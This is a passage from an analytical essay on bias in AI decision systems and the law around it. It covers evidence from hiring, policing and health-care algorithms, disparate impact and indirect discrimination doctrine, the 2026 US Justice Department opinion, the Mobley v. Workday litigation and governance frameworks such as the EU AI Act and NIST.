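Defenders of special rules reply that these averages leave out distinctive features of software, such as scale. A biased product can affect millions of people, far more than a prejudiced recruiter at one employer could.

Scale alone does not increase the number of victims. Suppose 100 recruiters each assess 1,000 women, and ten of the recruiters wrongly reject 30 women each out of prejudice. A single program that assessed all 100,000 women and wrongly rejected 3 in every 1,000 would also wrongly reject 300. Software has the advantage that a regulator would have to correct one program instead of finding ten recruiters. But the women would be worse off with the program in one respect, because they couldn't take their applications to an unprejudiced recruiter. Wang and colleagues note that discrimination by human employers is concentrated in a minority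 of firms, while the patterns they found appeared in models from every vendor they tested.

Secrecy alone doesn't distinguish AI from human decision-makers, because a police officer's reasoning is hidden from others just as a scoring model's workings are hidden from applicants. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) studied 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the White people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people, and only 1.7% of all frisks turned up a weapon.

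A standard analysis that adjusts for everything the officers wrote down reduces the gap to 3 or 4 points. This result is misleading because officers often gave reasons such as "furtive movements", which correlated with race but hardly predicted weapons. The researchers instead used the first two years of data to estimate each person's chance of carrying a weapon, then compared people with the same estimated chance in the next two years. Police frisked Black and Hispanic people about 15 points more often than White people with the same estimated chance. The researchers could do this only because officers had to fill in a form after every stop.

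Software can be easier to examine than human decisions. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove if the law requires appropriate records and access. In the pymetrics research, for example, Bommasani and colleagues reran the company's models to test what would have happened if every applicant had applied for every position. They found that each applicant would have been recommended by at least one model. Nobody could run the same test on the hiring managers of 156 employers. But the researchers needed the vendor's permission, which an applicant with a lawsuit would usually not get. Secrecy is therefore a better reason to require disclosure than to prefer human decisions.

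Real hiring data now give some support to the last reply, that shared software makes the same mistake about the same person everywhere. Among pymetrics applicants who applied for ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would produce. By contrast, Bommasani and colleagues found that the rejections in an earlier experiment, which sent 83,000 applications to large American firms, were consistent with employers deciding independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in a simulated job market, far more applicants get no interviews when all firms use the same language model than when they use different ones.

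Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that shared algorithms don't reduce the number of jobs. If 90 firms each hire one person from the same 100 candidates, ten people are left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. An applicant rejected by one firm may also become the next firm's first choice once higher-ranked candidates have taken other jobs. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when one ranking determines every outcome.

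This is a good answer to the charge that shared software shuts more people out, but it is less convincing about how long they stay out. If the same ten people are at the bottom of the list every year, unemployment will harm them far more than a single bad year would harm ten different people.

AI decisions are therefore not worse than human ones in general, and in some settings they are clearly better. A weaker form of the premise still holds, because shared errors are different in kind and harder for any one applicant to escape. A system that is better on average can also be worse for a particular group, as the recorded interviews were for women. Regulators require trials of new medicines for similar reasons, even when the disease is worse than any likely side effect.

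### Whether publicity can replace law

Companies usually fix faults that annoy their customers. Bias mostly hurts applicants, patients and defendants, who don't buy the software and often don't know it exists, so companies are under less commercial pressure to fix it. Bad publicity can partly make up for this.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), a follow-up to *Gender Shades*, retested the three companies' products on the same portraits. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, at least halving at each company. Overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the companies narrowed the gap without sacrificing overall accuracy.

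Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, error rates about as high as those of the named companies' products before the first audit was publicized. Amazon and Kairos could have read about the problem too, so the publicity seems to have prompted improvements mainly at the companies it named.

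This evidence is suggestive but limited. The first audit didn't test Amazon or Kairos, so their progress is unknown. The named companies also knew which portraits the auditors would probably use again, so some of the improvement might not carry over to other faces. Still, the evidence does show that companies could fix a serious bias quickly once they wanted to, which undermines any claim that the problem was too hard or too expensive to fix.

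Publicity also works only if someone outside the company can test the product. Anyone could send photographs to the face products and count the errors. Hiring software is much harder to test from outside, and buyers have to rely on what vendors tell them. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Raghavan and colleagues that found vendors' claims about reducing bias were often unsubstantiated.

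Even a vendor that tries to remove bias may miss it. pymetrics set out to remove bias from every model it built, and its own researchers, who pooled all the positions, reported no differences large enough to prompt scrutiny. In the pooled data, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. The adverse impact appeared only when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, as US guidelines require.

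Some companies also have reasons to keep outsiders from examining their systems. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) focuses on secrecy that companies and agencies choose. Organisations usually defend this secrecy by saying that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or help people game the system. These concerns can be genuine, but organisations can also use them to hide bias or careless design, and outsiders can't tell which is the case without the withheld information.

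They propose disclosure in stages. A company would first publish its error rates and outcomes for each group, which would reveal very little that competitors or would-be cheats could use. If the figures showed large differences between groups, or errors mostly in one direction, the company would have to disclose more unless it could justify its secrecy. Courts could restrict some of the details to a regulator or an independent expert. The first stage can be enough to expose a disparity, as when ProPublica established the gap in COMPAS's false positives without seeing the full formula.

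Publicity is weakest when an organisation profits from the practice or depends on it politically. Lawsuits were needed to change Meta's housing ads and to stop Robodebt. The premise that companies won't correct bias unprompted is therefore too sweeping, but publicity gets only some of them to act. It works best when the law gives outsiders enough access to find problems.

### The cost of correcting bias

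A duty to correct bias could do harm if the corrections make outputs less accurate. Google gave critics an example in February 2024, when its Gemini image generator answered requests for German soldiers of 1943 with pictures that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, and admitted that it had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. It stopped Gemini from making images of people for about six months.

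President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, used a similar example and told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The concern behind it is that a developer who corrects a model towards how society ought to look is making a political choice on behalf of millions of users, most of whom can't see that anyone has made it. If the model is used to screen résumés, the correction may lead an employer to reject somebody because of their race or sex.

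Wang and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this objection. They compared ten models before and after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The training multiplied the advantage for women and for Black candidates by about five, and the penalty for disabled candidates by about two and a half. In one set of safety training data they could examine, texts arguing for disabled people's equal standing were 34% rarer than those about gender and 40% rarer than those about race. A developer who focuses on the most discussed groups may therefore leave another group worse off.

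This doesn't mean developers should leave models uncorrected. Before the extra training, the models barely responded to qualifications, so their choices were even-handed but close to random. The training also serves many purposes besides reducing bias, and the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from attempts at fairness.

Some corrections for bias make a system more accurate. Predicting illness instead of spending made the health-care algorithm better at identifying patients' health needs, without falsifying anything. Testing Gemini with a few requests for historical images would have exposed its mistake before release. The Trump order is a special rule for AI justified by concerns about biased outputs, so the disagreement it raises is mostly about which outputs count as biased rather than whether to have rules.

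Levelling down is a different objection. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that many technical methods achieve equality by making some groups worse off without helping anyone. Suppose a scan detects 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another, and each group has 1,000 patients with cancer. A developer could equalise the rates by lowering the first group's rate to 70%, which would leave 200 more people with an undetected cancer without helping anyone in the second group.

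The three authors want developers to level up instead, by setting a minimum standard for every group and improving the system where it falls short. A rule could require the scan to detect at least 85% of cancers in each group. The developer couldn't meet that rule by making the scan worse for the first group. Improving the system takes better data or more testing, so it costs more than adjusting a threshold. The objection is a good reason to avoid laws based only on the gap between groups. It applies less to hiring, where the number of interviews is fixed, so a place that one applicant loses goes to another.

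Compliance also costs money. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance for a high-risk system worth about €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the system's value. A study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up.

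Fixed costs like these weigh most on small companies. A vendor the size of Workday could recover €300,000 by charging each customer about €26, while a start-up with five customers would have to charge each €60,000. If small vendors leave the market, more employers will buy from the same few large ones and share the same mistakes. Lawmakers can reduce this burden by limiting the heaviest duties to high-stakes uses, or by paying for public test data.

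The greatest harm from special rules for AI may be delay. If the bail algorithm would have allowed New York to jail 41.9% fewer people safely, then each year that rules delayed its adoption would keep people in jail unnecessarily. A rule that holds AI to a standard human decision-makers have never met can cause this kind of harm, which is unlikely to make the news. The obvious remedy is to hold both to the same standard, which would sometimes mean approving an imperfect algorithm because the existing practice is worse.

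Against these costs stand bills such as Robodebt's, which help the case for regulation only if the proposed duties would have prevented the scheme.

### Critics who think bias is the wrong target

Other critics think the usual case for AI governance does not go far enough. Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum argued in *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that treating bias as a technical fault makes harmful systems look repairable. Researchers and companies then work on making a system fair, and fewer people ask whether to build it at all. In one of their examples, a face recognition system that works equally well on everyone is also a better tool for watching everyone, including the minorities whom the biased version often failed to identify.

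The follow-up audit illustrates their point. It was a success by the usual measure, because the companies' products became much better at classifying darker-skinned women. Whether those women benefited depends on who uses such products and for what, and an error rate doesn't measure either.

When a system fails on a group because the data includes too few of its members, the usual remedy is to collect more data about them. Leavy, O'Sullivan and Siapera (2020) argue in *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence* that this can mean more surveillance of people whom the state already watches closely. They consider neutral data impossible, because somebody always decides what to record and how to label it. They would give people affected by a system a say in choosing its data and testing it. They would also base rules on the legal idea of discrimination, which doesn't assume that unbiased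 data exists.

Their argument is strongest where a group has reason to fear whoever holds the data. For example, a Black resident of a heavily policed district may gain nothing from a more accurate forecast of where to send patrols. The argument is weaker for the health-care algorithm, because the patients wanted the extra care and better information about their illnesses would have helped them get it. People discovered that these patients were missing out only because someone measured the algorithm's bias.

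Both criticisms affect what the new duties should contain. If an impact assessment covers only whether error rates are equal, a developer could pass it with an accurate and even-handed system for tracking protesters. The assessment would also have to cover the system's purpose, whether the people it affects would accept it, and whether the organisation should drop the project.

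## Discrimination that nobody intended, and who answers for it

Existing law mostly covers unintended discrimination, although those who argue for special AI rules assume that it does not. Courts in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union can rule against a neutral-looking hiring practice because of its effects, even if nobody meant to exclude anyone. The practice can be a height requirement, a written exam or a piece of software. But rejected applicants struggle to prove such a claim against a system they can't see, and it is still unsettled whether they can sue the company that built it.

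The American doctrine of disparate impact dates from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company had required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements kept out far more Black workers than White ones, and neither had much to do with job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that good intentions did not excuse such "built-in headwinds". In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment.

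### A claim against a CV screener, step by step

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs in an accounts department. The employer's screening tool shortlists 500 of the men and 350 of the women. The tool lowers the score of anyone with a gap of more than six months in their work history, and more women than men have such gaps because more women have stopped work to look after children. Nobody at the employer or the developer wanted to exclude women.

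A disparate-impact claim has three steps. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which wants to narrow the doctrine, summarises them in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

The applicant must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparity. Here the impact ratio for women is 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule, but the applicant also has to link the disparity to a specific practice. If the tool shortlists 450 men and 400 women once the gap penalty is switched off, the penalty accounts for most of the disparity. A language model that reads the whole CV may have no separate penalty to switch off. In that case, Title VII allows the court to treat the whole selection process as one practice if the applicant shows that its parts can't be separated for analysis.

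The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. It could compare the first-year records of accountants who had gaps with those of accountants who didn't. If the two groups made equally few errors, the defence would probably fail. Showing that the tool's scores agree with the employer's past hiring decisions would not help much, because past recruiters may have disliked gaps for no good reason.

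Even if the employer proves business necessity, the applicant can win by identifying an alternative that serves the employer equally well with less disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt. The alternative might be a short bookkeeping test, or the same tool without the penalty. A developer could test a modified tool by rerunning old applications through it, but the applicant usually doesn't have access to the tool or the applications.

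The remedies are also lighter than for intentional discrimination. A court can order the employer to drop the penalty, hire the applicants and give them back pay. Under Title VII, it can award punitive damages or damages for distress only if the discrimination was intentional.

### Written rules, learned patterns and untested choices

Disparate impact is only one of the legal theories that might apply to a biased tool. Legal Theory Blog's *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026) summarises a paper in which Edwin Eboigbe objects to treating "AI bias" as one phenomenon with one legal answer. Eboigbe separates three causes of bias and matches each to a legal theory.

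| Cause | Legal theory | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody deliberately wrote a discriminatory rule into the code | Disparate treatment | Software that rejects applicants above a certain age |
| The system absorbed a pattern from skewed data | Disparate impact | Amazon's tool, which marked down the word "women's" |
| Nobody tested a design choice, such as what to predict, for its discriminatory potential | A duty to investigate, which courts have barely developed | The health-care algorithm that predicted spending instead of illness |

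Cases about written rules are the easiest. The tutoring company iTutorGroup used rule-based software, not AI in the usual sense, that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men 60 or over. An applicant exposed this by submitting the same application twice with different birth dates. In 2023, the company settled for $365,000 with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

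Eboigbe more usefully points out that a good defence under one legal theory can be useless or even damaging under another. An employer accused of disparate treatment can answer that it never looked at results by race. That answer does not rebut a disparate impact claim, and if the law imposed a duty to investigate, the employer would be admitting that it had breached that duty.

The categories overlap more than the table shows. Amazon's tool learned a pattern from old résumés, but somebody chose to train it on those résumés and could have tested it sooner. Bias found in name-swap tests of language models is also hard to classify. If a model scores the same CV differently under a Black name and a White name, it treats people differently because of race in the everyday sense. But disparate treatment requires a discriminatory motive, and an employer that doesn't know about the racial disparity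 probably doesn't have one. An employer that learns of the disparity and keeps using the model would be in a much weaker position.

British law already has something close to a duty to investigate, though only for public authorities, which must have "due regard" to equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using face recognition software without trying to find out whether it was biased by race or sex. The court had no clear evidence that the software was biased, but it held that the manufacturer's refusal to reveal its training data did not excuse the police from checking.

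### Indirect discrimination in the UK and the EU

European lawyers call unintended discrimination of this kind indirect discrimination. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, an employer discriminates indirectly if a "provision, criterion or practice" that it applies to everyone puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the claimant suffers that disadvantage. It is not indirect discrimination if the employer can show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The EU's equality directives have nearly the same test, but require the means to be "appropriate and necessary".

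The main difference from American law is that in Europe the employer has to justify the practice it chose, whereas in the United States the applicant has to find a less discriminatory one. A European court is unlikely to call a practice necessary if a fairer one would have worked as well, so the employer in the example would have to explain why it needed to penalise gaps at all.

A British claimant doesn't have to explain why a practice disadvantages a group. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a skills test to be promoted. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of White candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants needed to show only that the test caused the disadvantage, although the employer could still show that a particular person had failed for an unrelated reason, such as not turning up. The ruling helps people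 challenge decisions made by opaque software, because an applicant who can show the disparity doesn't have to work out how the model produced it.

The EU's Court of Justice has gone further when the employer causes the opacity. In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, a Danish employer paid individual supplements that its staff could not understand, and women earned less on average. The court ruled that the employer had to prove its system did not discriminate. In a German case in 2012, however, it held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whom the employer had hired, although a refusal to disclose anything could count as evidence of discrimination. An applicant rejected by CV-screening software still needs figures for a whole group of applicants before any of these rules can help.

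European courts have already applied the test to algorithms. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against the delivery company Deliveroo, which ranked its riders partly by whether they turned up for booked sessions. The ranking made no exception for strikes, so it disadvantaged riders who took part in them. As with Robodebt, the system may have followed fixed rules rather than learned from data.

### The American dispute over disparate impact

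Since April 2025 the US government has been trying to limit the disparate impact doctrine. President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The Justice Department quotes the order's claim that the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the department whether the doctrine, as the EEOC applied it, was constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel replied on 9 June that it was not.

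The office's central argument is that fear of liability for unequal results gives employers a reason to adjust those results by race, since nearly every hiring requirement affects some groups more than others. The government can't constitutionally discriminate by race, and in the office's view it also can't pressure employers into doing so. The leading example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because White candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled that doing so was itself illegal discrimination.

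The office concludes that disparate impact is constitutional, but only as a way to "smoke out" hidden intent, a phrase from Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion in *Ricci*. It relies partly on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 case in which the Supreme Court read a section of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way. The office's reading would change each step of a disparate-impact claim.

| Step | EEOC's established approach | Office of Legal Counsel's approach |
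|---|---|---|
| Disparity | The employer may have to find out which part of its process causes the disparity | The applicant must identify the practice and show that it is the cause, from the first complaint onwards |
| Business necessity | The employer normally needs a study showing that the practice is valid for the job | The employer needs only a rational connection to a valid purpose, and courts presume that ordinary selection procedures have one |
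| Alternative | The employer should look for equally valid procedures with less adverse impact | The applicant must prove that an alternative is equally effective, costs included, and loses if this is reasonably debatable |

The office has a fair complaint about paperwork. The EEOC's guidelines, which four agencies adopted in 1978, list 34 essential items for documenting one common kind of validity study. A small employer would struggle to provide all of this and might well drop a useful test instead.

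Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021, defends the doctrine as a check on whether a hiring tool works. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) asks of any screening device, "does it actually measure what the job requires?" In a case the EEOC settled in 2021, a trucking company had rejected women as drivers because of a test, with no evidence that the test was related to the job. Many of the women had already done such work successfully. Burrows denies that the law forces employers to favour anyone, since it prohibits only unjustified disparities and protects every group. She also considers *Callais* irrelevant because it concerned the deliberate use of race to draw an electoral district.

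The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson make a similar case in an essay summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that Title VII does not require racial proportionality, and that the office gives no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. Hill (2026) reports in *DOJ Deems EEOC Protection Against Worker Discrimination Is Unconstitutional* that civil rights advocates worry that Black workers and other marginalised groups will find discrimination harder to prove.

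The office describes a real incentive but offers little evidence that employers commonly respond to it by discriminating. *Ricci* is a single case, and New Haven lost because it had no strong basis for expecting to be liable. At the hiring company pymetrics, about one position in ten showed adverse impact against Black applicants, which suggests that most selection tools can pass the EEOC's usual test. This evidence is not quite conclusive, because pymetrics had adjusted its models to reduce such gaps, and the office might object to those adjustments too.

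This objection could matter a great deal for AI. The office holds that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A developer that retrains a screening model because it shortlists too few Black applicants arguably does this. *Ricci* is more permissive, since the Supreme Court said that employers may consider, before anyone takes a test, how to make it fair to every group. A developer is therefore safer correcting a tool before employers use it on real applicants than discarding its results afterwards.

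The office never mentions AI, but its approach would probably protect the employer in the example. An employer can rationally think that accountants with an unbroken work history will be better at their jobs, whether or not this is true of its own staff. A tool that marked applicants down for the word "women's" would be harder to defend, since the word has no plausible connection to the work. Even then, the applicant would face a doctrine designed to uncover hidden intent, and software that has picked up a pattern from old data has none. The narrower doctrine is therefore poorly suited to the most common form of AI bias.

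The administration wants to narrow disparate impact law, which both sides agree also protects men and White people. Several recent language models favour women in tests, so a man rejected by such a model could use this law.

### What the opinion changes

The Office of Legal Counsel advises the executive branch, and its opinions don't bind courts. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a note for employers, explains that this opinion binds only the EEOC. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion doesn't amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims. An applicant can still sue an employer in federal court under Title VII, and the judge can ignore the opinion or find it persuasive.

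The EEOC has begun to act on the new policy. On 30 June it rescinded two documents nearly 40 years old, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) reports that the agency voted in October to drop its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records. The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its 1978 guidelines on hiring practices, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The four-fifths rule comes from those guidelines, so employers and auditors could lose the official basis for the rule, although courts could go on using it.

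The loss of federal enforcement matters more for software than for most other hiring practices. An applicant whom a model ranks 400th may never learn that a model was involved, while someone who fails a typing test knows about the test and can ask what it was for. The EEOC can demand an employer's records before anyone sues, but an applicant must first find enough evidence to keep a judge from dismissing their lawsuit.

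Employers that rely on the opinion also take a risk, because an employer that stops checking whether its tools predict performance will have little evidence to show a court when a private applicant sues. Husch Blackwell reports that a group of former agency leaders has warned employers about the opinion. But Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) tells employers to expect legal challenges to the doctrine based on the department's arguments. One of those challenges may reach the Supreme Court. Scalia predicted in 2009 that a "war between disparate impact and equal protection" would come sooner or later, and a writer for The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, thinks the question is ready for a Court that has changed greatly since then.

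State law is a further safeguard. States have their own discrimination statutes, and some, including Colorado, have passed laws specifically on AI. State courts don't have to follow the Justice Department's reading of Title VII when they interpret either kind of law. A ruling in the Workday case suggests that one state's law could protect applicants well beyond its borders.

### Mobley v. Workday

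Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has a disability. He filed a complaint with the EEOC in June 2021, the agency dismissed it in November 2022, and he sued Workday in February 2023, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). His case shows that a complaint can go to court without the EEOC's support. He says he often received rejections within minutes of applying, which suggests that no person had read his application.

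Mobley sued Workday, the software company, and none of the employers that had turned him down. This was a difficulty because discrimination law applies mainly to employers. The judge dismissed his first complaint but let him rewrite it, and Mobley then argued that Workday was an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent of the employers. The EEOC, then still under its previous leadership, filed a brief supporting him. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes the EEOC's argument that Workday acts as an employment agency when its software rejects or advances candidates before employers see them.

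In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the employment agency theory but let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Federal discrimination statutes define an employer to include its agents, meaning those to whom it delegates part of its work, such as a recruiter hired to reject weak candidates. Lin found it plausible that employers had delegated the same task to Workday's software. A spreadsheet that sorts applicants by a rule the employer typed in would not be an agent, because the employer would still be making the decision. Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, so the case depends on disparate impact.

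In May 2025 Lin allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim as a collective, which people have to opt into. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that she found a "unified policy" in the use of Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants", and notes that the legal standard at this stage is low. Workday had objected that its tools might affect applicants differently at different employers. Lin replied that the applicants shared an injury because they had been "denied the right to compete on equal footing with other candidates", as quoted in Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

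According to Workday's filings, employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, a figure that news reports often repeat. This doesn't mean that AI rejected them, because the software also handles ordinary recruitment administration and many customers never switched on the disputed features.

The age claim has one advantage over the others, which is that the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age discrimination out of its opinion because the Constitution treats age differently from race. Age claims are otherwise harder to win. An employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity. Two federal appeals courts, neither of which covers California, have also held that the age law's disparate impact rule protects employees but not job applicants.

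Two rulings in June 2026 favored opposite sides. In the first, Law360 reported, Workday won the right to withhold data from its bias tests under attorney-client privilege. Workday tells the public that it tests its products rigorously "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups", but the applicants can't use the data to check this. Companies can argue that some of them would stop testing if every bad result could become evidence against them. But secrecy may deprive applicants of the best evidence about which feature causes a disparity and whether a fairer version exists.

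On 22 June Lin ruled largely for the applicants. Workday had argued that California's discrimination laws did not cover people outside the state applying for jobs elsewhere. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that she held they could, because Workday had allegedly directed the conduct from its Californian headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment, to proceed, and dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. If the ruling on Californian law survives, it could matter far beyond this case, because many of the companies that build AI have their headquarters in California.

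By September the applicants were also asking to sue as a class, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). A class usually includes everyone affected unless they opt out, so it can be much larger than a collective. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age collective. The proposed classes would "sweep in millions of applicants" to hundreds of employers over six years, according to the filings that Bot Mutiny quotes.

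Workday's main defence is that recruiters at each employer chose whom to reject, so it argues that a court would have to decide job by job whether it had acted as an agent. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* in 2011, when it refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart as a class because thousands of local managers had made the decisions about their pay and promotion. Mobley's lawyers can respond that the same software scored applicants for many employers, an argument the women at Walmart didn't have. Its strength depends on how much each customer's settings changed the scores.

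Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 or more people in the collective. The applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what had caused the rejections. Workday adds that members of the collective report the same results, rejection or no reply, from both the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

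The comparison is weaker than it looks. Most applications anywhere end in rejection or silence, so both sets of employers would probably produce similar reports even if the software were biased. A useful comparison would test whether older applicants were rejected more often than younger ones at each set of employers, which requires the missing ages. The lack of proof that the AI scored particular people is a more serious problem for the applicants, although Workday and its customers presumably hold the records that would settle it.

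Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she accepts that agency has to be decided job by job, somebody rejected for 100 jobs might have to file 100 lawsuits, and a single employer may have too few applicants to reveal a statistical gap. If the applicants win, a developer could be held responsible for settings that its customers chose. Either way, employers remain responsible for discrimination caused by tools they buy.

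### Developers who pass the risk to their customers

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concludes that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to spot a risk or prevent harm.

A contract can leave the employer with most of the cost of a biased tool. Suppose a vendor charges an employer £20,000 a year for a screening tool, limits its own liability to one year's fees and makes the employer responsible for checking for bias. If ten rejected applicants each win £15,000, the employer pays £150,000 and can recover at most £20,000. The vendor knows far more about how the tool works but has much less reason to fix it. A large bank could negotiate better terms, but a small charity probably could not. The Equality Act makes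 agents liable alongside the organisations they act for, but a company that only sells a tool is not obviously an agent.

The committee took more than 70 written submissions and heard witnesses in ten sessions. It calls the law as a whole "patchy and confused". Many laws may apply to an AI system and many regulators deal with some of the harms, but no single body coordinates them, so some people will get no redress. The committee wants a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses. It also wants whoever is best able to prevent harm to be responsible for preventing it. The government had two months to respond, until mid-November 2026.

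On workplace discrimination, the committee makes a stronger case for changing responsibility and redress than for changing what the law prohibits. The Equality Act already prohibits unjustified indirect discrimination, and under *Essop* claimants don't have to explain why a practice disadvantages their group. A new regulator could help by obtaining the group figures that an individual can't get. But making developers solely responsible would go too far, because an employer can create a disparity with a good tool by setting an unreasonable cut-off.

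Some of the gap could be closed without a new statute. In a paper discussed in Legal Theory Blog's *Ali on the Right to a Fair Algorithm* (2026), Duha Ali asks how much of what voluntary AI principles promise can already be enforced in court. Ali matches the fairness principle to disparate impact law, but finds the promises of transparency and human oversight still unrealised, and cites the Workday ruling on bias tests. Ali looks to vendor contracts, negligence claims, company directors' duty of oversight and industry certification to close the rest of the gap. For instance, an employer with enough bargaining power could refuse to buy a tool unless the vendor agreed to share its test results and pay part of any award.

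Germany is revising its General Equal Treatment Act, and critics say the draft ignores the problem. Lorch and Streitbörger (2026), in *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern* ("A new law for yesterday"), give the example of a delivery service that locked a Black rider out of his work account because its face recognition check failed to recognise him.

The current German Act already covers indirect discrimination, as EU law requires, so it could cover the rider's case. The practical obstacles may be worse. A rejected applicant normally has two months from the rejection to claim compensation, which is little time to discover that software made the decision, let alone how it treated other applicants.

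## What governance frameworks require

Most governance frameworks for AI, voluntary or binding, contain the same five duties. Each answers a kind of failure that has already happened.

| Duty | A failure it answers | Main articles of the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the system before use | Australia's government began Robodebt after its own lawyers had advised that income averaging was unlawful | 9 and 27 |
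| Examine the data | A health-care algorithm predicted spending, and so underestimated how ill Black patients were | 10 |
| Test and monitor | Policing software can send patrols back to a district because of records that earlier patrols made there | 15 and 26 |
| Keep a human in charge | Dutch officials investigated families with high risk scores without knowing what had raised the scores | 14 and 26 |
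| Inform and explain | Job applicants can't tell whether software rejected them | 26 and 86 |

The frameworks differ more in who has to perform these duties, and in what happens to an organisation that doesn't.

### A triage tool under the NIST framework

The US standards agency NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides AI risk management into four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and breaks these down into 72 outcomes for an organisation to aim for. Suppose a hospital is considering buying a triage tool that reads emergency patients' vital signs and the reception nurse's notes, then rates how urgently each patient needs a doctor.

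The Govern function covers responsibility. The hospital names a senior doctor who answers for the tool and has the authority to switch it off. It also requires the vendor, by contract, to report any change to the model. Without these arrangements, the hospital and the vendor could blame each other if a patient were harmed.

Under Map, the hospital works out what the tool is for, whom it could harm and what it actually predicts. The tool may have learned to predict which patients earlier staff sent to intensive care. If those staff tended to underestimate illness in people who spoke little English, the tool will probably do the same. Mapping leads to a decision on whether to go ahead at all, and the hospital might conclude that it needs another nurse instead.

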